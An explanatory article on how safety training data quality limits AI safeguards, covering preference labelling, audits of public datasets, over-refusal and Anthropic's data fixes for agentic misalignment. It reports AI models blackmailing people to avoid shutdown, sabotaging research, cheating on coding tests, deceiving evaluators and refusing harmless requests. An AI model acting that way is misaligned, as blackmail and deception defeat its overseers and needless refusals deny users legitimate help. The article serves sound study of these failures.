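# How training-data quality limits the reliability of AI safety safeguards

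## How safety behaviour is trained, and what counts as good data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, first learn by predicting text, which alone does not make them reliably refuse dangerous requests. Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests, to be honest and to stay within the authority its users gave it. Many also train separate programs to screen the model's inputs and outputs. A safeguard is any such trained mechanism meant to prevent harmful behaviour. Its safety training data are the prompts, responses, preference labels, documents and reward signals it learned from. People supply some of these data, and other models supply much of the rest. Researchers disagree about how much the quality of the data limits the safeguard's reliability.

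### One request on its way through training

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the process with a user who asks a chatbot for help hacking a neighbour's wifi.

Before developers train a model on that request, they pretrain it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. Anthropic pretrained Claude Opus 5 on a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, according to the model's 2026 system card. A corpus of that size very likely contains guides to breaking into routers. Developers can filter the corpus, but they differ in what they filter for. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the corpus for Beam, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download.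 The company left detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

The final part of pretraining may matter more than its size suggests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of one small model on a final 500 million tokens (word fragments) of either web text or safety text, then gave all the copies the same later training. The copies that finished pretraining on safety text lost less of their refusal behaviour on all three benchmarks.

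After pretraining comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For harmful prompts such as the wifi request, Bai and colleagues produced these examples by having a model revise its own bad answers. They gave prompts written by crowdworkers to a model trained only to be helpful, which answered the wifi request by recommending a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. They then told the same model to criticise its answer, and its critique described the break-in as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. The model rewrote the answer to advise against the break-in and warn of legal trouble. The researchers paired the rewritten answer with the original request and trained on the result. This reduced human supervision of harmlessness to roughly ten written principles and a few worked examples.

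Reflection AI used a longer version of this recipe for Beam. A model received the company's safety policy and a request, then wrote several candidate answers, each with its reasoning. A second model discarded candidates that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it read as deliberation rather than a recital of rules. Reflection removed the policy from the prompt before training, so that the model being trained had to learn the reasoning itself. Safety examples made up 1.6 percent of this SFT dataset. The company used the dataset to train a dedicated "teacher" model, whose behaviour it later merged into Beam.

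A model with safety training can still write unsafe answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used such a model to generate its SFT answers but did not assume they were safe. It removed empty and malformed answers and audited samples from each category of harm. This is a sensible check, but it leaves many answers unread.

While SFT gives the model one answer to copy, preference data give it a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. For the wifi request, the pair might be the explained refusal and the VeryEasyHack answer, with the refusal labelled as better. Traditionally, a paid annotator chooses the better response. Bai and colleagues instead had a model choose, by presenting each pair as a multiple-choice question about a principle, and kept human labels only for helpfulness. Both sources remain in use. Anthropic still has crowd workers choose preferred responses,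 and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) combined human preference datasets with a synthetic safety blend.

A reward model, also known as a preference model, turns these labels into scores. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, sets out the usual mathematics. If the reward model gives the preferred response a score of $r^+$ and the rejected one a score of $r^-$, then the probability it assigns to the annotator's choice is

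$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Scores of 3.0 and 1.2 give a probability of about 86 percent. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Add ten points to both and nothing changes, so the labels settle which response ranks higher and leave open whether either is acceptable.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new responses to the wifi request, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its SFT version, because training for higher scores can lead it to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs.

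Reflection took its safety reward from a judge model with a simple rule. A response to a harmful request passes if it refuses or steers the conversation elsewhere, and a response to a harmless request passes if it answers. If an attacker has disguised the request, for example by encoding it, the judge also receives the plain intent behind it. The company generated some of the tasks synthetically and got the rest from outside vendors, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During RL, the teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 percent in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. The merging stage that followed reversed part of the gain and most of the loss. Developers therefore have to train against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, at the same time as harmful compliance. The older method of training on human preferences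 is also still in use. The training recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) includes newly collected preference data and a new reward model.

Every stage so far changes the model itself. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads a request or a draft response and can block it. Anthropic used both approaches for Claude Opus 5. It trained the model towards a written "constitution" of values, and it runs real-time classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) shows the separation most clearly. It covers two products with identical weights, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for general access, and Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If a model agreed to help with the neighbour's wifi, a classifier could still block the answer. But a classifier also learns from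 examples, so bad data can make it less reliable too. And anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier, which leaves the trained disposition as the only one of these safeguards.

### What makes the data good

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observed that little was known about when one preference dataset is better than another, or even what "better" means. Part of the difficulty is that "quality" covers four properties, and a dataset can have any of them without the others. Invented examples based on the wifi request show how each can fail.

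The most familiar property of good data is correct labels. Suppose an annotator comparing the refusal with the VeryEasyHack answer means to choose the refusal but clicks the wrong button. The dataset then records the harmful answer as the better one. Shen and colleagues model label noise as this swap of the chosen and rejected responses.

Labels should also measure what the developer intends to teach. Suppose both responses to the wifi request are harmful. One lists every step of the break-in, and the other lists half of them and adds that hacking is illegal. The annotator correctly marks the second as better because it is less harmful. But the developer wanted to teach the model what is safe, and this pair teaches it that half the instructions with a disclaimer deserve a higher score. Checking the labels for errors won't reveal the problem, because the annotator answered the question correctly.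 Nor will the reward model's formula, which contains only the difference between the two scores. Methods that rank several responses can have the same problem. *SURE* (2026), a framework for building safety data, uses the response with the highest safety score as the SFT example and forms preference pairs from differences in score. It also has people proofread or augment some of the responses, which matters because even the highest-scoring response may be unsafe.

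Good data also needs good reasoning in the responses, which a dataset can lack even when every label is right. If a thousand requests like the wifi one are each paired with the sentence "I can't help with that", every refusal is correct, but the examples don't show whether the problem was the word "hack", the neighbour's ownership of the network or the missing permission. A model trained on them might well refuse a student who wants to test the security of her own router. Bai and colleagues had a similar problem in their earlier work, where the assistant often refused controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. They made explaining objections a goal of the new method. Later developers have taken a similar approach. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the recipe for safety examples begins with a short reasoning trace on why a request may be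 unsafe, and a set of response modes then determines whether the model should refuse with a brief explanation, point to a helpline or answer only the harmless part.

The last requirement is coverage of the situations that matter. A dataset could contain ten thousand flawless conversations about hacking, with correct labels and thoughtful refusals, but none in which the model can use tools. If a developer then deploys the model as an agent that controls a laptop, a user might tell it to get the machine online by any means it can find when the only network in range belongs to a neighbour. Nothing in the data covers this case, because the user hasn't asked a harmful question and the harm would come from a command the model runs rather than from anything it tells the user. Reflection included tool-use tasks in its safety RL, with dangerous tool calls and with hostile instructions planted in the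 material an agent reads, but most of the mixture was still single-turn requests.

### Kinds of error, and unfamiliar situations

Label errors can be random or systematic, and a count of wrong labels doesn't distinguish the two. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the example. In the definition that Shen and colleagues use, every pair has the same probability $p$ of a swapped label, whatever the prompt and responses contain. Systematic errors depend on the content and follow a pattern that a model can learn. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If tired annotators scattered the mistakes by chance, the error is random. If the mistakes are all on requests that begin with "for a school project", the error is systematic, and a model could learn to give harmful help when it sees that phrase.

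Real annotators make systematic errors. Bista lists biases towards longer answers and towards fluent, confident answers that are wrong. Bai and colleagues traced the evasiveness of their earlier assistant to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement is an error, since two reasonable annotators may rank the same pair of answers differently. For that reason, Bista warns against treating preference labels as ground truth.

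The other distinction is between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. In-distribution performance is how well a safeguard works on new examples of the same kind as its training data, such as more chat requests about wifi from the same pool of annotators. A situation is out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the training data, as the laptop agent does. Good results in-distribution do not guarantee good results out-of-distribution. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on growing portions of four public preference datasets and tested them on both held-out examples and a broader benchmark. More data generally improved results on the held-out examples, but it did not always improve them on the benchmark and sometimes made them worse. The content of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. Reward models trained on one safety-focused dataset scored highest on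 the benchmark's safety tasks at every sample size.

RL can also change how a model writes, so that it produces responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores for those responses are less trustworthy.

### Two meanings of "limits"

The claim that data quality limits safeguards can be read in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, no safeguard can be better than its data. One testable version is that if 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the safeguard will err in at least 10 percent of comparable cases. A single well-measured safeguard that erred in only 3 percent would refute that version. In the weak sense, worse data make safeguards less reliable, other things being equal. A 3 percent error rate is consistent with this as long as cleaner labels would have lowered it.

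The clause about other things being equal matters because training method and model size also affect safety behaviour. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method, and not just the data, changed how refusal works inside the model. When Reflection enlarged its safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe fixed, over-refusals fell by 48.7 percent in relative terms, but the pass rate on harmful requests also dropped by 3.1 percent. Neither finding contradicts the strong reading, since other factors can still change reliability below the ceiling set by the data. But they mean that an unreliable safeguard is not, by itself, evidence of bad data.

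Hardly anyone disputes the weak reading. The debate is mostly about the strong one, because much practical advice depends on it. If the strong reading is true, no improvement in training method or model size can make up for faulty data, and developers should repair the data before they expect the safeguard to improve.

People disagree about how far data quality limits safeguards. Some argue that flawed data cap what safeguards can do, and they point to the faults that audits have found in real datasets. Others think today's failures come from particular gaps and mistakes, which better data can fix. A third group worries more about the future than the present. They argue that once AI systems exceed the people or models that oversee them, nobody will be able to supply labels good enough to train on.

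The views differ on four questions. Do models average out the errors in their data, or learn them? Does safety training carry over to situations missing from the data? Can a model learn better behaviour than a less capable supervisor can teach it, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation? And can developers tell, before something goes wrong, whether the data were good enough?

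## The view that flawed data caps what safeguards can do

People who think data quality caps safeguards start from the fact that training pushes a model towards whatever its examples, labels and scores favour. The procedure has no separate record of what the developer intended, so it trains the safeguard to match the judgements in the data, including the mistaken ones. If annotators marked a harmful answer as harmless, for example, training penalises a model that classifies it as harmful.

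Ambiguous labeling rules and gaps in the data also make safeguards less reliable. If nobody tells annotators whether a general explanation of how people break into wifi networks counts as harmful, each annotator decides alone, and the model learns a boundary that no one chose. When the data contain no examples of a certain kind of request, the model's response to such requests depends on whatever it learned elsewhere in training.

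Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, apply the argument to preference data. Every label on a sensitive request reinforces either a refusal or an answer, so an annotator who misreads the request can push the model towards giving harmful help or refusing harmless questions. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, make the broader claim that the main bottleneck in alignment has moved from model design to data quality.

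Systematic errors worry this camp most, because the usual checks can miss them. A common way to find bad labels is to train a model on the dataset and look for labels to which it assigns low probability. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, compared this method with a review by seven people that took about two years. The reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 percent of the test pages. The automated method estimated the error rate at 2.0 to 6.0 percent and caught at most 22.8 percent of the wrong labels. Where mistakes were common and consistent, the model had learned them as the convention and assigned them high probability. The same could happen with a safety dataset whose annotators share a misunderstanding.

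### "Safer" is not "safe"

Much of the evidence for this view comes from audits of public datasets. The best known is Helpful and Harmless (HH-RLHF), which Anthropic released in 2022. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 1,000 citations of it and more than 200 models trained on it. For its harmlessness portion, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, then picked the more harmful of two replies. The other entered the dataset as "chosen". Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm, to get more varied conversations. The conversations did vary, with some workers asking about violent crime and one asking the model what it would write in alphabet soup.

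Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the chosen conversations, about 4,200, and found only 11.8 percent of the replies acceptable in their own right. In another 44.5 percent, the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful and had been chosen only because the alternative was worse. In one pair, a self-described detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder, and both replies go along with it.

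These numbers are less reliable than they look. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and read most of them only once. When they relabelled 400, the totals barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their three categories also have no obvious place for ordinary answers to innocuous questions, which the workers sometimes asked. Still, only a very large error could turn 11.8 percent into a comfortable majority.

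Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) found a similar problem in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* while preparing data for an experiment on training methods. They wanted pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge every response in HH-RLHF's single-turn conversations and in PKU-SafeRLHF, another public preference dataset.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
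|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response judged unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response judged safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 | 3,969 |

Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs survived, or 11.8 percent.

The PKU-SafeRLHF figure is the more damaging one. Annotators there marked the safer of two responses, so a correct label can still favour a harmful one, as in the wifi example with half the break-in instructions. Separate safety labels for each response can guard against this. BeaverTails, a related dataset from the same group that overlaps substantially with PKU-SafeRLHF, has such labels. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, its own annotators considered 45 percent of the preferred responses harmful, which the rankings alone would not have shown.

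The 87.2 percent for HH-RLHF should not be read as an error rate, because many of those pairs probably had nothing to do with safety. Some are clearly bad. In one, a user asks for a senator's home address, and the chosen response is "Sure, what's your question?" while the rejected one is a refusal. But "rejected" in this dataset often means less helpful. Kumar and colleagues examined 49,388 pairs, and the counts that Chehbouni and colleagues give imply that the harmlessness portion holds only about 44,800, so the sample must include helpfulness pairs. If a user asks for a recipe, both answers will normally be safe, which makes the pair useless for safety training but doesn't make its label wrong.

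The mixture also helps explain why one audit found 43.7 percent of chosen responses harmful and the other only 6.6 percent, in nominally the same dataset. The choice of judge may explain some of the remaining difference. A single AI model produced every count in the table. Kumar and colleagues checked it against human labels on 200 responses, and it agreed with 93.0 percent of them. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had rated safe a response that people considered unsafe. If it behaved the same way on the datasets, the 82.2 percent figure is an underestimate. However, those 200 responses came from the models in their experiments, not from the datasets. Three other AI judges agreed with the human labels only 82.0 to 91.0 percent of the time, so another judge could have produced a noticeably different table.

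*CourtGuard* (2026) used a stricter test. It audited content that an AI system had flagged as a policy violation despite the existing label, and changed the label only if three human auditors all agreed with the system. It reported flip rates of 14.67 percent for BeaverTails and 14.44 percent for ToxicChat. These rates are much lower than 82.2 percent, but they aren't comparable with it because they measure how often the label on a single item was wrong. They also leave out harmless content that annotators had marked as harmful, because the audit focused on harm that the labels had missed.

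### Over-refusal as a fault in the data

Bad labels matter only if models learn from them. To test whether they do, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B). They chose models that had not been through extensive safety training, so any safety behaviour would have to come from the dataset. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses as they stood, including the nonsensical and harmful ones. It then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model.

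The researchers then tested the models on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which superficially resemble unsafe requests.

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness portion only | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 61.24% | 33.74% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness portion only | 1.40% | 0.08% |
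| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 44.24% | 16.00% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness portion only | 0.98% | 0.13% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 62.54% | 25.95% |

The flawed data did produce a safeguard, but a crude one. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of the outputs of the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, against 0.1 percent for the one trained only on the helpfulness data, and often the model was apologising for not understanding. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model replied that it didn't understand the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for key phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the "refusals" in the table are really confusion. One would expect this from models that had imitated a dataset in which 44.5 percent of the sampled "harmless" replies were failures.

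Refusal rates also varied by group. The researchers took safe prompts about discrimination and swapped in 50 identity terms. The GPT-2 model refused 92 percent of prompts about African Americans and 88 percent of those about Hispanic people, but only 20 percent of those with the word "older" and 30 percent with "young". These differences roughly follow the data. Words like "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness portion, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the portion where workers tried to provoke harm. A model could easily learn from this to treat a group's name as a sign of harm.

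To test that explanation, the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of the identity terms and trained the models again. The GPT-2 model's refusals fell from 33.74 to 23.18 percent on safe XSTest prompts, but they also fell from 61.24 to 49.18 percent on unsafe ones. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. The association with identity terms therefore probably explains some of the refusals of safe prompts, but the filter also removed useful safety examples.

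Many researchers regard over-refusal as a trade-off for safety. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the original work on the dataset, and about half described the loss of helpfulness this way. Chehbouni and colleagues think this view understates the role of poor data. Helpfulness and safety do conflict when a user asks for instructions to kill someone, since the helpful answer is the harmful one, but refusing a harmless question because it mentions an ethnic group makes a model less helpful without making it safer.

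Lyu and Rahmani's labelling system shows how a dataset can teach over-refusal even when every request is read correctly. An AI model records facts about each request, such as its topic and whether it asks how to do something, and fixed rules turn those facts into a label. If the topic is sensitive and the request asks for a method, the rules label a refusal as justified and a substantive answer as harmful. Chemistry is listed as a sensitive topic, so if a student asked how to carry out a titration for homework, the AI model could record every fact correctly and the refusal would still get the better label.

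Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 pairs labelled this way. It refused 85 percent of 655 toxic prompts, but also 41 percent of 1,319 benign prompts that resembled unsafe ones. It is unclear how much of that 41 percent is due to the rules, because the model and the training method also affect it. In a separate check of 200 prompts, their system's AI model failed to produce a usable record for eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm. A request without a usable record gets no label, so the same failure while building a training set would leave out examples in one of the areas where they matter most.

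If over-refusal is partly a fault in the data, different data should reduce it without making the model less safe. Lyu and Rahmani cite Karaman and colleagues, who trained very cautious models on answers from a stronger model and reported fewer needless refusals at a similar level of safety. Kumar and colleagues' results are also consistent with this. After ordinary DPO on their cleaned pairs, their models refused at most 1.6 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 16 to 34 percent in the 2024 audit. But they used much newer and larger models, so the cleaning may explain only a little of the difference.

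### Alarming words

A model that reacts to the name of an ethnic group has learned to respond to a word rather than to what the user wants. The same may happen with words that sound dangerous. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, rely heavily on alarming language that real attackers would avoid. Models that refused the great majority of these requests complied with most of them once the alarming language was removed, even though the harmful purpose was the same.

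This finding is about test data and bears on training data only indirectly. Golchin and Wetter argue that developers' internal tests and training probably rely on the same cues, because models from different companies, with different training methods, all failed in the same way. That's a reasonable guess, but the altered requests may have been unfamiliar in other ways too, and a model can fail on unfamiliar requests even if its training data never taught it to look for alarming words.

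*Protect* (2025) links data quality to safeguard performance more directly. Its developers gathered public text and image datasets to train a safety classifier, then checked the labels by hand and found that many came from keyword tagging and ignored context. A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would block a nurse's question about overdoses and pass a politely worded threat. The developers found the fault early enough to address it. They had a larger AI model reconsider each label and explain its decision, then checked samples of its changes.

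### Can a model do better than its labels?

The audits give good evidence that public safety data contain many faults and that small models learn some of them. To show that these faults cap what safeguards can do, the audits would also have to show that a model can't be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Song and colleagues at Google have evidence that it sometimes can.

Researchers searched HH-RLHF for pairs in which the wrong response was marked as better. A model with about nine billion parameters flagged pairs whose labels clashed with those of similar pairs, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked which of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers then trained the smaller model on the dataset with DPO. On clean pairs, it preferred the labelled response 71 percent of the time. On the confirmed errors, it did so only 41 percent of the time, so it usually favoured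 the response marked as worse, despite having trained on that label. Repairing or removing the flagged pairs and training again from scratch improved accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 percent overall.

These results suggest that models don't simply inherit every error. The many correct labels on similar requests probably outweighed the few wrong ones. But Song and colleagues designed their search to find labels that differ from those on similar requests. If annotators had made the same mistake on every similar request, the search would have missed it, and the model might well have learned it, as happened with the scanned documents. Experiments that add wrong labels on purpose can better distinguish isolated errors from consistent ones, because the researchers know where all the errors are.

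Kumar and colleagues' work also gives some support to both sides. Besides their cleaned set, they assembled about 45,000 pairs from BeaverTails, which they believe stayed noisier even after filtering. They trained versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen3-8B whose original safeguards had been removed. After ordinary DPO on the noisier pairs, LLaMA gave harmful responses to 72 percent of prompts on average across three benchmarks, compared with 24 percent after training on the cleaned set. For Qwen, the figures were 59 and 33 percent. This is roughly what we would expect if flawed data capped what safeguards can do, although the two sets also differ in size and prompts, and each result comes from a single training run.

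The researchers then kept the noisier pairs but trained the models on them in stages, from easy to hard. Qwen's rate of harmful responses fell from 59 to 23 percent, lower than ordinary training had achieved with the cleaned data. LLaMA's fell only from 72 to 66 percent. For Qwen, at least, the data had not been the limiting factor. Someone who thinks flawed data caps what safeguards can do could reply that 23 percent is still high, and that the same method brought Qwen down to about 4 percent on the cleaned data.

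### Data that outsiders can't inspect

The strongest objection to this view is that the audits may have examined the wrong data. Leading developers keep most of their current safety training data private, and it may have little in common with the datasets they or others once released. HH-RLHF is four years old, and its faults date from a period when crowdworkers compared two weak answers without a definition of harm. Developers now rely much more on written policies and AI judges. Reflection AI's judge, for example, passes or fails each response separately, so a harmful response can't pass just because another one was worse.

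Newer methods have weaknesses too. Lyu and Rahmani cite two studies of AI judges. Norman and colleagues tested two judges in production use and found them very consistent when asked the same question again, with a reliability above 0.95, but severely biased by the order in which the responses appeared. A consistent judge with a bias is more likely than a tired crowdworker to produce systematic errors. Schwinn and colleagues found that AI judges of harmfulness can do little better than chance on the unusual material that adversarial testing produces.

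The behaviour of finished models is some evidence that private data are better. Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment on the original release of LLaMA-3-8B, with Meta's safety training intact. After the same additional DPO, this version gave harmful responses to none of the AdvBench prompts and 6.7 percent of those in SorryBench, another safety benchmark. The stripped version, which had to relearn its safety behaviour from the cleaned public data, gave harmful responses to 18.7 and 28.0 percent respectively. Stripping out a safeguard may make it harder to relearn, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the public data. AdvBench is also one of the two collections that Golchin and Wetter criticised for their alarming language. An outsider can't tell from scores like these whether Meta's data were better in general or only matched the test better.

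## The view that better data fixes today's failures

Most of the evidence for this view comes from inside the companies, because only a leading model's developer can retrain it on better safety data and see what changes. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made the case in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. Despite the title, it shows him at his most optimistic about alignment.

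A year earlier, Leike had been nervous because developers were rapidly scaling up RL and the first models trained with a lot of it behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations, and most models of that generation would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Later models did much better. Anthropic's main measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to make another misbehave in a difficult scenario and a third judges the transcript. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) behaved much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (May 2025), and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) behaved better still. Leike says OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

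Leike concludes that simple interventions work very well. To stop blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic made some SFT examples, RL prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling, and the rate of such behaviour fell to "essentially 0". He also expects models to keep improving gradually, which would let developers update their safeguards with each version. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, makes a similar argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Leike limits his claim to models whose work people can still read and understand.

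If this view is right, a developer who finds a failure can work out what the data lacked, add it and test again. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example, describing how Anthropic dealt with the blackmail. Leike credits Kutasov with most of that work, so his essay and the study offer largely the same evidence.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

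In 2025, Anthropic tested models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's emails and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. Researchers use the term agentic misalignment for harmful action, such as blackmail or sabotage, that a model takes on its own in a test scenario to protect its goal or itself.

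Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour in the Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was mostly to blame. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chats without any tool use. That had been enough when people mainly used the models to chat, but it didn't teach them how to behave as agents. Judged by the four properties of good data, the coverage was poor, though the labels may have been fine.

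A gap in the data doesn't explain why the model would choose blackmail in particular. The researchers think it treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as "Claude". Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, so its effect weakened when the model played someone else. But the model still misbehaved quite often as Claude, so the name can explain only part of the problem.

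The researchers also point out that misalignment fell during RL, even in a baseline model that had received none of their new data. If RL had been teaching the model to blackmail people, more RL should have increased misalignment. This is better evidence against the first explanation than the second, because the RL in that experiment used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result can't rule out a side effect of training on other tasks, such as coding.

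### Correct behaviour was not enough

The obvious way to fill the gap was to train on situations like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of "honeypots", scenarios that give an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They used an AI judge to keep only transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the remaining transcripts, which numbered about 10,000 and totaled about 30 million tokens.

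Although every training example showed the right behaviour in a situation very similar to the test, training reduced the misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers also tried filtering the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RL, but this worked even worse than the AI judge. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in this setting. That would be unsurprising if it had learned mostly from comparisons of chat replies. It also suggests that a developer's existing tools for judging quality may have the same gaps as the dataset they are meant to repair.

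Changing the responses worked much better. The researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, and removed the instructions before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only transcripts with good behaviour. Training on these reduced the misalignment rate to about 3 percent, and enlarging the dataset to about 85 million tokens brought it down to about 1 percent.

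The AI behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so the improvement probably came from how it explained its choices. In one transcript written without the extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged boats could sabotage a rival system, and it mostly discusses its goals and the rival's safety failures before declining. In a transcript written with the instructions, an AI could alter performance data to protect itself from an unfair metric. It reasons that this would be falsifying records, then plans to finish its urgent work and object to the metric through proper channels. A judge that checked only whether the AI misbehaved would give both transcripts the same label.

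The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts and repeated some of the measurements. The "reasoning" here is the explanation a user would see, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking mode in all these datasets.

### Advice for people in dilemmas

Training on close copies of a test can improve the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this when training on honeypots lowered the measured rate of agentic misalignment but didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. They consider such training risky because it makes the test less useful for finding any remaining problems.

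They therefore built a dataset that looked very different from the test. In these conversations, a human faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. One user, for example, manages cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10 percent of network capacity, but attacks now move faster than the approvals. He asks how far to raise the limit for automated responses. The assistant declines to choose a number. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automation more authority. The assistant has no tools here, and nobody is threatening to shut it down.

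The researchers produced the dataset in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's written constitution into smaller sections.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a prompt for each scenario.
4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it, for example by removing background that a real user would be unlikely to give.
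5. Claude wrote a first response, with a system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrote the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

Three million tokens of this data achieved the same improvement as 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment, ahead of models trained on either size of honeypot dataset. The study's introduction gives the model's rate of agentic misalignment as zero, although its later figures imply about 1 percent.

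To find out which steps mattered, the researchers removed some of them and trained again. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2 percent, which was within the margin of error. Without step 6, in which Claude rewrites the responses, the rate was 19 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22 percent, so the dataset reduced misalignment only slightly without the rewriting.

That seems odd at first, because the responses from step 5 already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and similar instructions had worked very well for the honeypots. One possible reason is that a honeypot transcript shows the model how to act in the kind of situation it will face in the test, while advice to a power company doesn't. A model trained on advice has to work out the behaviour from the principles, so it may need a much better explanation of them.

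Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the first responses and the improved ones. It was prone to agentic misalignment, but it could produce good training examples when it was given the relevant principles and a chance to revise. So developers may not always need human experts or a stronger model to improve their data.

### A constitution and some stories

The advice dataset changed how Claude learned to respond in conversation. Before training the model to hold conversations, Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change how it predicted AIs would behave. They used synthetic document training, which trains a model on AI-written texts that resemble pretraining documents, such as articles and stories.

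Some of the documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. To vary the documents about the constitution, Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided these into several thousand subtypes, and wrote several documents for each. Another instance of Claude rewrote the drafts, and a final step scored them for consistency with the constitution. The researchers asked for documents in a range of tones, including some that criticised the constitution. Converting the constitution documents into questions and answers made them less effective at teaching the model what the constitution contains.

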